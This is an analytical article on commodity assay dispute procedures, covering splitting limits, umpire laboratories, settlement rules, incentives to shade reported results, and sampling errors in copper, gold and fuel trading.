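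The hard part is choosing *S*. A chemist can easily measure the scatter of replicates within one laboratory, but that scatter shows only repeatability, and the splitting limit has to allow for reproducibility.

ISO's *Petroleum and related products* (2025), a draft international standard for testing fuels, gives the variance of a laboratory's average of *k* results as σ₁² + σ₀²/*k*. Here σ₀ is the standard deviation within a laboratory and σ₁ is the additional standard deviation between laboratories, so averaging more results reduces only the within-laboratory part of the variance.

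The draft includes figures for the octane number of gasoline. In 95% of cases, two results from one laboratory should differ by no more than 0.2, and two results from different laboratories by no more than 0.7. If each laboratory averages three results, the limit between laboratories falls only to 0.68, and no number of replicates would bring it below 0.67.

A chemist who put the within-laboratory scatter into the t-test formula, again with three results each, would get a limit of about 0.16. Two laboratories working normally would differ by more than that on nearly two-thirds of samples. The formula is sound if *S* and the number of results describe the variation between laboratories, but if they come from replicates in one laboratory, the limit can be several times too narrow.

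A limit based on trials among many laboratories can be too wide for two firms that trade with each other. If their laboratories' octane results always differ by 0.5, apart from the small scatter within each laboratory, the difference would exceed the limit of 0.7 in only about one sample in forty. The 95% applies to pairs of laboratories across the industry, but a buyer and a seller may use the same two for years.

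### Two gold feeds at Asahi Refining

Murray applied the formula to doré that Asahi Refining received from two mines owned by the same company. The doré from both mines was about 80% gold, but one mine's also contained 3% arsenic and 0.65% lead, while the other's had only a trace of arsenic and 0.08% lead. These impurities can make the metal separate as it cools, so that samples from the same melt differ.

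Murray compared the standard deviations of four replicate gold assays for 75 separate melts of the two feeds. On average, the spread was seven times as large for the feed with more arsenic and lead. The spread rose with arsenic content up to about 1%, then stopped rising, at least up to 7%.

The refiner and the mines used a splitting limit of 0.10%, or about 2.5 troy ounces of gold per lot, for both feeds. The table gives the results.

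| | High arsenic and lead | Low arsenic and lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lots with repeat assays or additional samples at Asahi | 80% | None |
| Lots that went to an umpire | 27% | 5% |
| Limit from the formula | 0.32% | 0.064% |
| Predicted umpire rate at that limit | 8% | 12% |
| Umpire cases that Asahi won | 80% | 86% |

The 0.10% limit was too narrow for the first feed, judging by its replicates, and slightly too wide for the second. Asahi's chemists ran more replicates to make up for the scatter in the first feed, often using almost the whole sample, but more than a quarter of the lots still went to an umpire. Under the calculated limits, the first mine would have had far fewer disputes and the second more than twice as many.

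A 95% limit should send about 5% of lots to an umpire, but Murray predicted rates of 8% and 12%. The actual differences between the refiner and the mines were therefore larger than the replicates implied, as one would expect from the octane figures.

The rates for the first feed also do not fit a normal distribution. If every difference over the limit went to an umpire, 27% of differences exceeded 0.10%. With normally distributed errors, fewer than 1% would then exceed 0.32%, even if one laboratory had a constant bias. Murray's figure is 8%, so some lots probably had much larger errors than the rest, because of uneven samples or mistakes. An umpire is most useful for lots like these, but the 2.8*s* rule gives little indication of how common they are.

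Asahi's success with umpires also casts doubt on the assumption that both sides have the same standard deviation. Two equally good, unbiased laboratories would each win about half the cases. Murray concludes that the refiner and the mine laboratories are not equally matched, because the refiner has more resources, more specialised staff and a longer record of how its methods perform. The two sides also run different numbers of replicates. Murray therefore treats the calculated limit as a guideline, and has used it when a proposed limit seemed unsuited to the material or when data were scarce.

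The win rates measure how often each laboratory was closer to the umpire, not how often it was closer to the true gold content. The umpire's own assay of a difficult material may be wrong, and Murray warns refiners not to rely on it. The win rates also cover only disputed lots. Asahi had given most of the arsenic lots additional testing before it reported a figure, so its record on those lots partly reflects effort that the mine and the umpire may not have matched.

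Murray does not give the number of umpire cases. A win rate of 86% requires at least seven cases, and seven cases at an umpire rate of 5% imply about 140 lots, so these figures must come from a larger set than the 75 melts. Nobody tested the predicted rates by trading under the new limits. The study covers two feeds from one company and a single refiner, which was a party to the disputes. It is good evidence that one limit can suit two materials badly, but it does not give a general figure for how wide a limit should be.

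### Dispute rules based on laboratory trials

Standards bodies avoid the problem with replicates by having many laboratories test the same materials by the same method. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2003) reproduces ISO 5725-6, a 1994 international standard for measurements in general. Its reproducibility limit, *R*, is 2.8 times the standard deviation between results from different laboratories. The standard presents this as a rule of thumb for non-statisticians.

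If two laboratories' results differ by no more than *R*, they may use the average. If the difference is larger, they look for the cause. Each checks its own repeatability, and then they swap samples or test a material of known content, which can reveal whose results are biased. If no such material is available, they agree on a third laboratory. The standard has no formula for combining the three results and leaves any arbitration procedure to the contract. This process takes longer than the one used in the concentrate trade, where an umpire's result can settle the price even if nobody finds out why the results differed.

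ASTM's *Standard Practice for Utilization of Test Data to Determine Conformance with Specifications* (2020), from an American standards organisation, sets out a full procedure for petroleum products:

1. If the supplier's and receiver's results differ by no more than *R*, they average them.
2. If the difference is larger, they discard both results and test the retained sample again. They average the new results if these agree within *R*.
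3. If the new results also disagree, a referee laboratory tests the sample. The parties average all three results if the highest and lowest differ by no more than 1.2*R*.
4. If the three are further apart than that, they average the closest pair.

ASTM expects laboratories with little bias between them to settle about 95% of cases at the first step and 95% of the rest at the second, so only about one case in 400 would reach the referee. A concentrate contract with an equally wide limit would let either party call for an umpire in one case in 20.

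The second round of tests saves money when the first disagreement happened by chance, but it also gives biased laboratories another opportunity to agree by luck. In the copper example, with *R* at 0.28 points and a bias of 0.15, the two laboratories would disagree on 18% of lots in the first round and on 18% of those in the second, so only about 3% of all lots would reach the referee.

ASTM tries to address bias before a dispute arises. The 2020 edition requires laboratories to show, through comparison programmes, that they have no systematic bias against the industry average. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Utilization of Test Data to Determine Conformance with Specifications* (2024) replaces this with a numerical test. A laboratory must come within 0.7*R* of the accepted value on an agreed check material, or within two standard deviations of the average in a comparison programme. Two laboratories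 could still pass with errors in opposite directions. When a pair often needs a referee, ASTM also advises both laboratories to check how they run and calibrate the test.

The 2020 edition also allows for laboratories of unequal precision, a problem Murray suspected at Asahi. If one laboratory's standard deviation is 0.05 and the other's is 0.15, the plain average has a standard deviation of 0.08, worse than the more precise laboratory's result alone. ASTM weights each result in inverse proportion to its variance. The more precise result then counts nine times as much as the other, and the weighted average has a standard deviation just below 0.05. The concentrate contracts described earlier weight both parties' results equally, regardless of their laboratories' precision.

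The ISO draft for fuels relies more on repeated testing. If two single results differ by more than *R*, each laboratory obtains at least three more, and they compare the averages against a slightly smaller limit. If the two laboratories still cannot agree whether the fuel meets the specification, a neutral third laboratory joins them. All three test an agreed sample, at least three times each if there is enough of it. If one laboratory's average is too far from the other two, they leave that average out.

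In the draft's worked example, gasoline must have an octane number of at least 95.0. The supplier finds 95.1 and the recipient 94.7. The difference of 0.4 is within the limit of 0.7, so the best estimate is the average, 94.9, which is below the minimum. The recipient disputes the batch, and both laboratories discard their results and test again. The supplier's three new results average 95.07 and the recipient's 94.90. The overall average is 94.985, which rounds to 95.0, so the gasoline passes.

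The two estimates, 94.9 and 94.985, differ by far less than this test can reliably detect. The laboratories agree on the measurement, but the outcome depends on which set of results the parties use and how they round. A splitting limit cannot help here because it applies to the gap between the two results, not their distance from the threshold.

ASTM has the parties decide in advance who should bear the risk of error. They choose the probability, *P*, of accepting a product whose true value is exactly at the specification limit. That probability determines an acceptance limit, which may be on either side of the specification limit. The average of two laboratories' results has a standard deviation of 0.255*R*, or about 0.18 octane numbers in the ISO example. The acceptance limits for the gasoline would be as follows.

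| Type of specification | Chance of accepting fuel at exactly 95.0 | Lowest average accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Non-critical | 95% | 94.7 |
| Equal sharing of risk | 50% | 95.0 |
| Critical | 5% | 95.3 |

The first average, 94.9, would pass on the non-critical line and fail on the other two. ASTM recommends the critical setting where the receiver needs strong assurance that the product meets the specification. The parties must agree on *P* before testing. Lau (ASTM Standardization News, 2012) explains that such disputes are common because a supplier normally tests a batch once and ships it if the result passes. If the true value is right at the limit, the customer's test has an even chance of failing.

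ISO has a similar method. It was optional guidance in the 2025 draft, but *Petroleum and related products* (2026), the final edition published in June, makes it a formal part of the standard.

### The best use of a third result

Once a third laboratory has reported, the parties need a rule for combining the three results. If all the laboratories are unbiased and their errors follow the same normal distribution, the mean is the most precise choice, with a standard deviation of 0.58*s*. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition gives the standard deviation of the median as 1.16 times that of the mean, which makes it 0.67*s*.

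The closest-pair rule does worse. With only three results, two will often be close together by chance, so their agreement is little reason to trust them over the third. *Properties of certain statistics involving closest pair in sample of 3 observations* (Lieblein, 1952) studied this problem for the US National Bureau of Standards. For normal errors, the mean of the closest pair has a standard deviation of 0.80*s*, while the mean of two results picked at random has a standard deviation of 0.71*s*. Under these conditions, discarding a result at random gives a more precise average than discarding the one furthest from the others.

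These figures apply when three laboratories test every lot. In trade, the third laboratory tests a lot only when the first two disagree. *On the Conditional Distribution of the Mean of the Two Closest* (Visagie and Lombard, 2019) analyzes this case, using a rule that averages the third result with the nearer of the first two, even when the third lies outside their range. This rule almost always gives the same answer as the closest-pair rule.

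They found that with normally distributed errors, the final results cluster around two values, one above the true content and one below it. The earlier copper example had the same jump, where an umpire's result just above 28.40% led to a settlement of about 28.50%, and a result just below it led to about 28.30%. Over many lots the errors favour neither side, but if the true content is 28.40%, the rule moves the settlement away from the umpire's nearly correct figure.

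The result depends on how the errors are distributed. Under the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more large errors than the bell curve, Visagie and Lombard found a single cluster around the true value. They compared both distributions with pairs of ash measurements from 199 batches of coal. The Laplace distribution fitted somewhat better, but neither distribution clearly failed the test, and Visagie and Lombard caution against drawing a firm conclusion from one set of data.

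The table compares the rules for copper assays when *s* is 0.10 percentage points and the splitting limit is 0.30. It shows each rule's typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points. In the first column, all three laboratories have normally distributed errors, and the first two results differ by more than the limit. In the second, one party's result also contains a gross error of one percentage point, which a weighing mistake might cause.

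| Settlement rule | Ordinary errors only | One party wrong by a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two parties, no umpire | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Mean of all three | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Middle-of-three | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Umpire alone | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Concentrate contracts (mean of umpire and nearer party, or the middle result if the umpire's lies outside the other two) | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Closest pair | 0.12 | 0.07 |

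If the laboratories make only ordinary errors, buyer and seller would get a more accurate settlement by averaging their own results than by hiring an umpire under any of the four trade rules. This is because they cannot tell from the gap between two unbiased laboratories' results how far the average is from the truth. For example, errors of +0.20 and −0.20 produce a gap of 0.40 and a correct average, while two errors of +0.20 produce no gap and an average that is 0.20 too high.

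An umpire improves accuracy when one party has made a large error, and the rules' accuracy ranking then almost reverses. The closest-pair rule becomes the most accurate because it discards the bad result, while the mean of all three keeps a third of the error. The rule in the concentrate contracts does slightly worse than the closest pair because the umpire's result lies outside the other two about half the time, and the settlement is then just the sound party's figure. The middle-of-three rule is never the best in the table, but its typical error hardly changes between the two columns, so it is a reasonable choice for traders who do not know how often gross errors occur.

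The best splitting limit therefore depends on the kind of error the parties fear. If large mistakes are rare and ordinary scatter causes most disputes, a limit wider than 2.8*s* saves umpire fees and makes the average settlement more accurate. The argument for a narrower limit is stronger where a laboratory is unreliable or samples are uneven, as some of the arsenic lots at Asahi may have been.

ASTM's procedure uses the mean of the three results when they are reasonably close together, and the closest pair only when one result is far from the other two. ASTM concedes that using the closest pair does not strictly follow statistical principles. By then the laboratories have usually used up the sample, so they cannot test it again.

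## Does the procedure reward honest reporting?

A seller who reports more copper than its laboratory found usually profits from it. If the two parties' reports are within the splitting limit, they settle on the average, so every 0.10 points the seller adds to its report raises the settlement figure by 0.05. Esbensen and Vogel concede that a party can submit any figure it likes, but they say anyone who tries to manipulate the result faces a "near certainty for a heavy punishment", by which they mean the umpire's fee. They offer no data and do not say how large the fee is. Vogel works for Alfred H. Knight, an inspection company that sells umpire assays.

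### What an overstatement is worth

Suppose a buyer and seller trade a 500-tonne lot of copper concentrate with a splitting limit of 0.30 percentage points. The seller's, buyer's and umpire's laboratories are unbiased, and each one's results have a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points. The buyer reports honestly. If the two parties' results differ by more than the limit, they use the middle-of-three rule, and the party whose result is further from the umpire's pays an illustrative fee of $2,000. One percentage point of copper in the lot is five tonnes, worth about $60,200.

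If the seller adds 0.20 points to its result, the chance that a lot goes to an umpire rises from 3.4% to 24%. The other 76% of lots settle at the average of the two parties' results, which is 0.10 points too high. Disputed lots settle about 0.02 points too high after the umpire's analysis. Over all lots, the seller gains an average of 0.080 points, or $4,800 a lot. The seller's result is further from the umpire's in 79% of disputes, so the seller pays the fee on 19% of lots, compared with 1.7% if it reports honestly. The table gives the same calculation for other overstatements.

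| Seller adds (points) | Lots that go to an umpire | Average gain per lot | Extra fees per lot | Net gain per lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8% | $2,800 | $100 | $2,700 |
| 0.20 | 24% | $4,800 | $300 | $4,500 |
| 0.30 | 50% | $5,400 | $900 | $4,500 |
| 0.50 | 92% | $3,900 | $1,800 | $2,100 |
| 1.00 | Nearly all | $3,400 | $2,000 | $1,400 |

Esbensen and Vogel are right that a seller who overstates by a large amount almost always pays the fee. A seller who adds 0.50 points pays it on about 90% of lots. A seller who adds 0.20 points pays it on fewer than one lot in five, though it would almost certainly pay at least once over a cargo of twenty lots. But over that cargo, the second seller would expect to pay only about four fees, or $7,600, and to gain $96,000 on the copper.

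Raising the fee can deter larger overstatements, but some small overstatement remains profitable whatever the fee is. A fee of $28,000 would cancel the gain from adding 0.20 points, but the seller could still make about $1,800 per lot by adding 0.10. For small overstatements, the gain grows in proportion to the overstatement, while the extra risk of paying the fee grows roughly with the square of the overstatement.

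Penalties work better when cheating is all or nothing. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) analyses sales in which the buyer's money is held in escrow and either party can start a dispute by staking a deposit. An arbiter decides who was honest, and the winner recovers the deposit and takes the escrowed funds. A suitable deposit gives both sides a reason to be honest only if the arbiter does not rule against honest parties too often. In an assay dispute, an honest buyer facing an overstatement of 0.20 still loses 21% of the time, and when both sides are honest, one of them has to lose. A penalty large enough to deter a dishonest seller would also fall on honest ones.

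If the splitting limit were narrowed to 0.20, adding 0.20 points to a report would gain $3,800 a lot instead of $4,800, but one honestly reported lot in six would go to an umpire. Very wide limits are more dangerous. Sabin Metal's *Contract Details* claims that some refiners of used catalysts try to raise the limit from the usual 1% of the metal content to 5% or 10%. Sabin is a refiner and names no competitor, but the arithmetic supports the warning. On a $1 million shipment with a 10% limit, a refiner could understate the metal by 8%, almost never face an umpire, and pay $40,000 too little. With a 1% limit, the same report would go to an umpire every time.

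The threat of an umpire also depends on a party being willing to call one. Under the contract terms in Law Insider's *Designation of Umpire Sample Clauses*, the parties settle on the average even when the gap exceeds the limit, unless one of them calls for an umpire within 10 or 20 days. If the gap is 0.40 points on a 500-tonne lot, averaging costs each side about $12,000 compared with its own figure, so it is worth risking a $2,000 umpire fee. On a 20-tonne lot, averaging costs each side about $480, and an honest buyer would probably accept the seller's overstatement.

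### When the buyer understates too

The buyer has the same incentive as the seller, but in the opposite direction. Suppose each side can either report honestly or shift its result by 0.20 points in its own favour. The table shows what each would gain or lose per lot, including fees, compared with payment for the true copper content.

| | Buyer honest | Buyer understates by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller honest | Each loses $30 | Seller loses $4,900, buyer gains $4,400 |
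| Seller overstates by 0.20 | Seller gains $4,400, buyer loses $4,900 | Each loses $760 |

The seller does better by overstating whatever the buyer does, and the buyer likewise does better by understating. When both do so, their distortions cancel on average, but 76% of lots go to an umpire at the two firms' expense. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side follows its own interest and both end up worse off than if they had been honest.

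### Medians and final offers

A median partly protects against extreme reports. Suppose the buyer reports 29.20% copper and the umpire finds 29.30%. If the seller's honest result is 29.60%, the median is 29.30%, and it stays there even if the seller claims 35%. Under an average of the three, every extra point the seller claimed would add a third of a point to the settlement. But if the seller's honest result is 29.10%, the median is the buyer's 29.20%, and any claim above 29.30% raises it to 29.30%. An exaggerated report can therefore raise the median, but never past the higher of the other two results. The seller in the first table profits from adding a full point because the higher of two honest results is, on average, 0.056 points above the truth.

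The standard theoretical case for medians comes from Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980). Moulin considered voters choosing a point on a line, such as a tax rate, where each voter has a favourite point and likes the outcome less the further it is from that point in either direction. A voting rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misstating their favourite. Moulin showed that every strategy-proof rule that is also efficient and treats voters alike pools the votes with a smaller number of fixed ballots and takes the median.

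The middle-of-three rule has this form, with the seller and buyer as the two voters and the umpire's result as the one fixed ballot, since neither side can change it. But Moulin's voters report the outcome they want, while assayers are supposed to report what they measured. The seller wants the highest possible copper content and the buyer wants the lowest. If both voted sincerely in Moulin's sense, they would submit absurd figures and the umpire's result would always be in the middle. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect honest assays.

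Some trade formulas reward extreme claims less than the median does. Under the concentrate contracts that average the umpire's result with the nearer party's, a seller who overstates by a full point gains only $1,700 a lot, less than the fee. The same overstatement gains nothing under the closest-pair rule, or if the umpire's figure decides alone. But for an overstatement of 0.20 points, the concentrate formula only reduces the seller's gain from $4,800 to $4,600, because three-quarters of the lots never reach the umpire.

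Economists have studied a similar problem in wage disputes. Stevens (1966), in *Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?*, proposed final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer. This was meant to make each side offer something reasonable, for fear of losing to a more reasonable offer. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, showed that the offers still differ, and differ more when the parties are less certain what the arbitrator thinks. The more risk-averse party makes the more moderate offer.

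The size of the gap follows from a trade-off. If a union raises its demand by a dollar, it gains that dollar whenever the arbitrator picks its offer, which happens half the time. But the midpoint between the offers also rises by 50 cents, so the arbitrator picks the employer's offer slightly more often, and the union loses the whole gap each time the higher midpoint switches the choice. For parties who care only about the average outcome, the two effects balance when the gap is 1/*f*, where *f* is the probability density of the arbitrator's opinion at its median (Armstrong, 2004, *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*). For a normal distribution this is 2.5 standard deviations. Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, found gaps of two or more standard deviations for most common distributions. In one of Armstrong's examples,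 risk aversion halves the gap.

If traders used this rule with an umpire whose standard deviation was 0.10, and both knew the true copper content, the seller would report 0.125 points too much and the buyer 0.125 points too little. The concentrate contracts partly follow the rule, because when the umpire's result lies between the two parties' figures, they give half the weight to the figure nearer that result.

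Armstrong also found that if an arbitrator gives any weight to the simple average of the offers, the parties move their offers apart without bound, however risk-averse they are. An assay exchange has the same flaw when the two results are within the splitting limit, because they are averaged. Averaging stops beyond that limit, which removes most of the reward for exaggerating.

Wage data roughly fit the theory. In *Negotiator Behavior Under Arbitration*, Bloom and Cavanagh (1987) found that unions and employers in New Jersey pay disputes from 1981 to 1984 were on average 3.0 percentage points apart under conventional arbitration, where the arbitrator may compromise, and 1.7 points apart under final-offer arbitration. But wage offers are openly bargaining positions, while an assay comes with a chemist's signed certificate, which probably restrains many firms more than the fee does. Bazerman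 and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, found that the offers also influence the arbitrator's award, though less when they are far apart. The parties' results can't influence an umpire laboratory in this way if it tests a sealed sample without seeing them.

### Repeat tests and unequal laboratories

A firm can bias its result without falsifying any measurement. Suppose the seller's laboratory runs four assays of its portion and the seller reports the highest. If the standard deviation within the laboratory is 0.05 points, the highest of four will be about 0.05 points above their average. That is worth about $1,500 a lot, or $30,000 on a cargo of twenty lots, and raises the chance of going to an umpire only from 3.4% to about 4%. A milder version is to retest only when the first result is disappointing, which a chemist might do in good faith.

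The parties could prevent this by fixing the number of assays in advance and exchanging every result. The London Bullion Market Association (LBMA) already asks for this in its gold proficiency test, where each laboratory submits four to six individual results as well as their mean (Hofmans, 2013, *Proficiency Testing Scheme for Gold*).

Repeat testing can also make a result more accurate. Murray reported that Asahi had high win rates at umpire, but this does not imply that the mines exaggerated. Suppose both sides are honest and unbiased, but one laboratory's results have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the other's 0.15. With a limit of 0.30, the more precise laboratory would win about 90% of disputes. The loser-pays rule then acts as a charge for having a less precise laboratory, which falls mostly on smaller firms.

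The procedure may also favour the stronger party. Under Umicore's guideline, the refiner takes all the samples and the parties choose an umpire from the refiner's list of three. The customer pays for extra shipping, administration and analysis unless the parties agree otherwise. Another contract, in Law Insider's *Common use of Umpire Analysis Clause in Contracts*, lets the seller nominate the umpire if the parties cannot agree. It also splits the fee equally, so the party whose result is further from the umpire's pays no larger share.

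In *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, Fluet and Gabuthy (2014) model parties who spend money to influence an arbitrator. Final-offer arbitration reduces this spending but causes more errors in the award. They favour conventional arbitration when accuracy is very valuable or the parties have similar capacities, so a large gap in resources can change which procedure is best.

### Trading with the same firm again

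If a seller adds 0.20 points to every lot, the average difference over twenty lots will clearly show that the two laboratories disagree, but it will take the buyer longer to show which one is wrong. About five of the twenty lots would go to an umpire, and the seller would lose about four of them. An honest seller with an unbiased laboratory has a 19% chance of losing at least four out of five. After four such cargoes, the dishonest seller would have lost about 15 of 19 disputes. The honest seller would lose at least 15 only about 1% of the time.

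Even then, the buyer could not tell whether the seller had lied or had a badly calibrated laboratory. In either case, the buyer can respond by asking for a joint test of a material of known content.

Retaliation in kind is a weak deterrent. A seller who overstates by 0.20 points on one cargo of twenty lots makes about $89,000 more than by reporting honestly. If the buyer responds by understating by the same amount on every later cargo, and the seller keeps overstating, each firm loses about $14,500 a cargo compared with honest trading. The seller's original gain would take more than six cargoes to cancel. Losing the customer would cost a mine far more, so a buyer with other suppliers has a stronger threat than a buyer tied to one mine.

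### Who checks the umpire?

An umpire's bias has a limited effect when both parties are honest. If 3.4% of lots go to an umpire that reads 0.10 points high, the middle-of-three rule moves the settlement by no more than about $200 a lot on average. The bias matters more if one party knows about it, because a seller who expected a high-reading laboratory could exaggerate more with less fear of losing.

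Commercial ties could also bias an umpire. SGS's *Party/Umpire Analysis* (2013) advertises party and umpire assays from the same laboratories in the Netherlands, Canada and Peru, and promotes the Canadian laboratory's long-term relationships with clients. LBMA's *Spotlight on North American Gold & Silver Refining* reports that the firms that witness the handling of gold and silver often serve as umpires too. It lists corruption and falsified results as risks of the business, and describes reducing them by using separate companies for supervision, assaying and umpire work, and by having more than one person check each result.

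Keeping these roles apart is harder when there are few laboratories. Four large listed companies dominate commercial testing of geological samples, according to LBMA's *The Geochemical Laboratory Industry 1980 to 2025* (2025). One clause in Law Insider's collection rotates the work among four umpires and excludes any that assays for either side or represents either side at the weighing and sampling. The clause does not mention other work, so a laboratory could apparently earn most of its income from testing the seller's exploration samples and still serve as umpire.

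Umpires have a commercial reason to stay neutral, because both sides usually have to accept them. Bloom and Cavanagh found that unions and employers each preferred arbitrators who seemed to have favoured their side in the past. If traders do the same, a laboratory known for high results would please sellers but lose buyers' approval. This protection is weaker where one party writes the list of umpires. A large refiner sees many umpire results and could learn which laboratories tend to report low values, while a customer with one shipment a year could not.

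Outside checks mostly concern competence. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, lists Alfred H. Knight's laboratories in its *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) as accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Accreditation means that assessors have examined a laboratory's methods and management, not that they have checked the assay in a particular dispute.

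Ring tests check the results themselves by having many laboratories analyse the same material. Gafta (2026) requires its approved analysts to take part twice a year. It scores each result by how many target standard deviations it is from a reference value, and two or more is a fail. An analyst who fails once gets a warning, and one who fails the same test in two consecutive rounds is suspended.

This catches bad laboratories but can miss a steady, moderate bias. Suppose a laboratory's results have the target standard deviation but average one standard deviation too high. It would fail about 16% of tests and would take an average of 45 rounds, or more than 20 years, to fail two in a row. Traders cannot look for such a pattern because Gafta keeps each laboratory's scores confidential. Laboratories also know which samples are ring tests, so they may take more care with them than with ordinary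 samples.

In the LBMA's gold test, 34 of 40 laboratories came within two target standard deviations in 2012, and 38 of 40 did in 2013. Hofmans suggests that feedback from the first round may have helped, but the second sample was also purer. One laboratory confused percent with parts per thousand, so its results were wrong by a factor of ten.

### Evidence from actual trade

There is little evidence on how often traders shade their assays. The LBMA's account of corruption and falsification includes no specific case, and Sabin's accusation comes from a competitor. The LBMA began regular monitoring of refiners after users of precious metals raised concerns that some bars might not match their marked assays (LBMA, 2009). But a mismatch could come from poor assaying as easily as from fraud. Murray's win rates do not show how much, or in which direction, the parties' results differed.

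Trading firms hold the data that could answer the question. Datamine's *Umpiring Charges*, for example, describes software that can calculate fees from the number of umpire lots a firm has won and lost. A researcher with the exchanged assays could check whether sellers' results are consistently higher than buyers', and whether this changes when the same laboratory works for the other side. Deliberate shading might also make differences cluster just inside the splitting limit, where a party gains the most without calling in an umpire, whereas ordinary laboratory error would not.

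## Which errors can an umpire assay not correct?

An umpire can correct a mistake made in a party's laboratory, but not one made before the sample was divided. The buyer, the seller and the umpire usually test portions of one primary sample, the material that a sampler first takes from the lot. If that sample contains a higher proportion of copper than the lot, all three laboratories will report too high a figure even if they test their portions accurately. Under one contract on Law Insider, the smelter takes and prepares the primary sample using reasonable procedures that the buyer chooses.

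### What the difference between two assays reveals

Each result is the lot's true copper content plus an error in taking the primary sample (*P*), an error in dividing it (*D*) and an error in analysis (*A*):

seller's result = true content + *P* + *D*₁ + *A*₁

buyer's result = true content + *P* + *D*₂ + *A*₂

When the parties subtract one result from the other, *P* cancels and leaves (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + (*A*₁ − *A*₂). The gap they compare with the splitting limit therefore contains no information about *P*. The umpire's result includes the same *P*, so it cannot reveal the error either.

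ISO's *Copper, lead and zinc sulfide concentrates* (1998) calculates the size of these errors for a 500-tonne lot with 31.2% copper. A mechanical cutter takes 12 kg of the lot from a moving conveyor every two minutes, and thirty cuts make a primary sample of 360 kg. A second cutter reduces this to 1.2 kg, which a rotating divider splits into eight portions of 150 grams. The chemist grinds one portion and tests one gram of it. The current edition, ISO's *Copper, lead, zinc and nickel concentrates* (2021), uses the same formulas and starting figures.

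| Step | Standard deviation (points) | Variance | Does the gap between two assays include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the primary sample | 0.055 | 0.0030 | No |
| Reducing it to 1.2 kg | 0.018 | 0.0003 | No |
| Dividing the 1.2 kg into portions | 0.013 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| Analysis | 0.050 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| Total | 0.077 | 0.0060 | |

The variance of the first step is the variance between single cuts (0.3²) divided by the number of cuts (30). Doubling the number of cuts would halve it.

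If the buyer and seller each assay one of the eight portions, their results should agree within 0.14 points on 95% of lots. Both results also contain the same error from the first two steps, which has a standard deviation of 0.058 points, worth about $3,500 on the lot at the November 2026 copper price. This shared error makes up more than half the variance of a single result, and assaying all eight portions would not reduce it.

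Esbensen (2017), a consultant on sampling, told a conference of assayers that sampling errors are typically many orders of magnitude larger than analytical errors. In ISO's example, the two are almost the same size. Esbensen's claim is more plausible for coarse or patchy material than for a fine concentrate on a well-equipped conveyor.

A plant can measure the random part of *P* by putting alternate cuts into two containers and assaying the two samples separately. ISO gives results for ten lots of copper concentrate sampled this way. The pairs differed by 0.01 to 0.06 points, which implies a total standard deviation of 0.024, less than a third of the figure in the worked example. But the same cutter takes both samples, so if it takes too much rich or poor material, both will be wrong by the same amount.

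In some trades each party takes its own sample, perhaps one at the loading port and the other at discharge. The gap between their results then includes two primary sampling errors. Esbensen, in *Sampling expertise for the accounts department, CEOs and board members*, imagines a seller who reports 27.45% and a buyer who reports 23.40%. Each suspects the other's laboratory, although uneven material could explain the whole difference. With the errors in ISO's example, a limit of 0.14 points would send 19% of lots to an umpire if the parties sampled separately, compared with 5% if they shared a sample. An umpire that tested a portion of the seller's sample would tend to agree with the seller, even if the buyer's sample represented the lot better.

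### How a sample goes wrong

The basic rule in both editions of the ISO standard is that every possible cut from the stream must have the same chance of entering the sample. Breaking this rule can bias the sample. Holmes, in *Incorrect sampling practices always have significant economic consequences*, describes iron ore cutters that miss some of the coarser particles because they are too narrow or move too fast. If those particles are richer in iron, the sample understates the shipment's iron content and the seller is underpaid.

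No splitting limit would catch a bias of 0.1%, which Holmes estimates would cost $23,250 on a shipment of 250,000 tonnes, or about $23 million a year for a company that loads 1,000 ships. The estimate takes the bias as 0.1% of the iron present. A bias of 0.1 percentage points, the unit in which laboratories normally report, would also go undetected and would cost $37,500 a shipment.

*Costs and benefits of fit-for-purpose sampling solutions* (Bruce and Minnitt, 2022) reports an inspection that found faults like this at an iron ore terminal that exports more than 200 million tonnes a year. The makers had built the cutter shallow to fit the space available, so ore bounced out of it. It was also too small to cross the whole stream, and its drive was too weak to move it at a constant speed. Bruce and Minnitt estimated that proper equipment would cost $4.2 million.

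Precious metals can be uneven too, as the arsenic and lead in Asahi's gold showed. *Measuring Percentage Sampling Variability to Improve Metal Balance Control* (Cupido, 2023) reports four samples from one batch at Rand Refinery in South Africa. Three gave between 94.60% and 94.65%, and the other gave 95.58%. If the refinery had taken only the high sample and divided it among three laboratories, they might all have reported about 95.6%. The high figure could also be an assay error, which a second test of the same sample would have shown.

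Ring tests do not expose sampling errors. Esbensen and Vogel point out that the organisers often grind the test material finer than a commercial sample and sometimes check that the portions match before sending them out. This is a fair way to compare laboratories, but the results do not show how well anyone sampled a cargo.

### Esbensen and Vogel's remedy

Esbensen and Vogel call the difference between the settlement assay and the lot's true content the "mismatch vs gap". In their diagrams, a cluster of two or three results moves up or down relative to the true content while the distances between the results stay the same. The parties settle as usual wherever the cluster lies, because they check only whether their results are close to each other.

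The argument is sound and follows from *P* cancelling out. But Esbensen and Vogel do not measure the error on any cargo. They acknowledge that it may be small or large and that nobody estimates it, and the only amounts of money they give are the prices of a kilogram of gold and of platinum. The paper therefore shows that the procedure can miss a serious error, but not how often it does.

To remedy this, Esbensen and Vogel propose that every contract include a sentence requiring all sampling and division to follow the Theory of Sampling, with full documentation. They write that this sentence "will solve all problems". The French engineer Pierre Gy developed the theory between 1950 and 1975. It classifies the ways sampling goes wrong and sets out how to eliminate or reduce each one.

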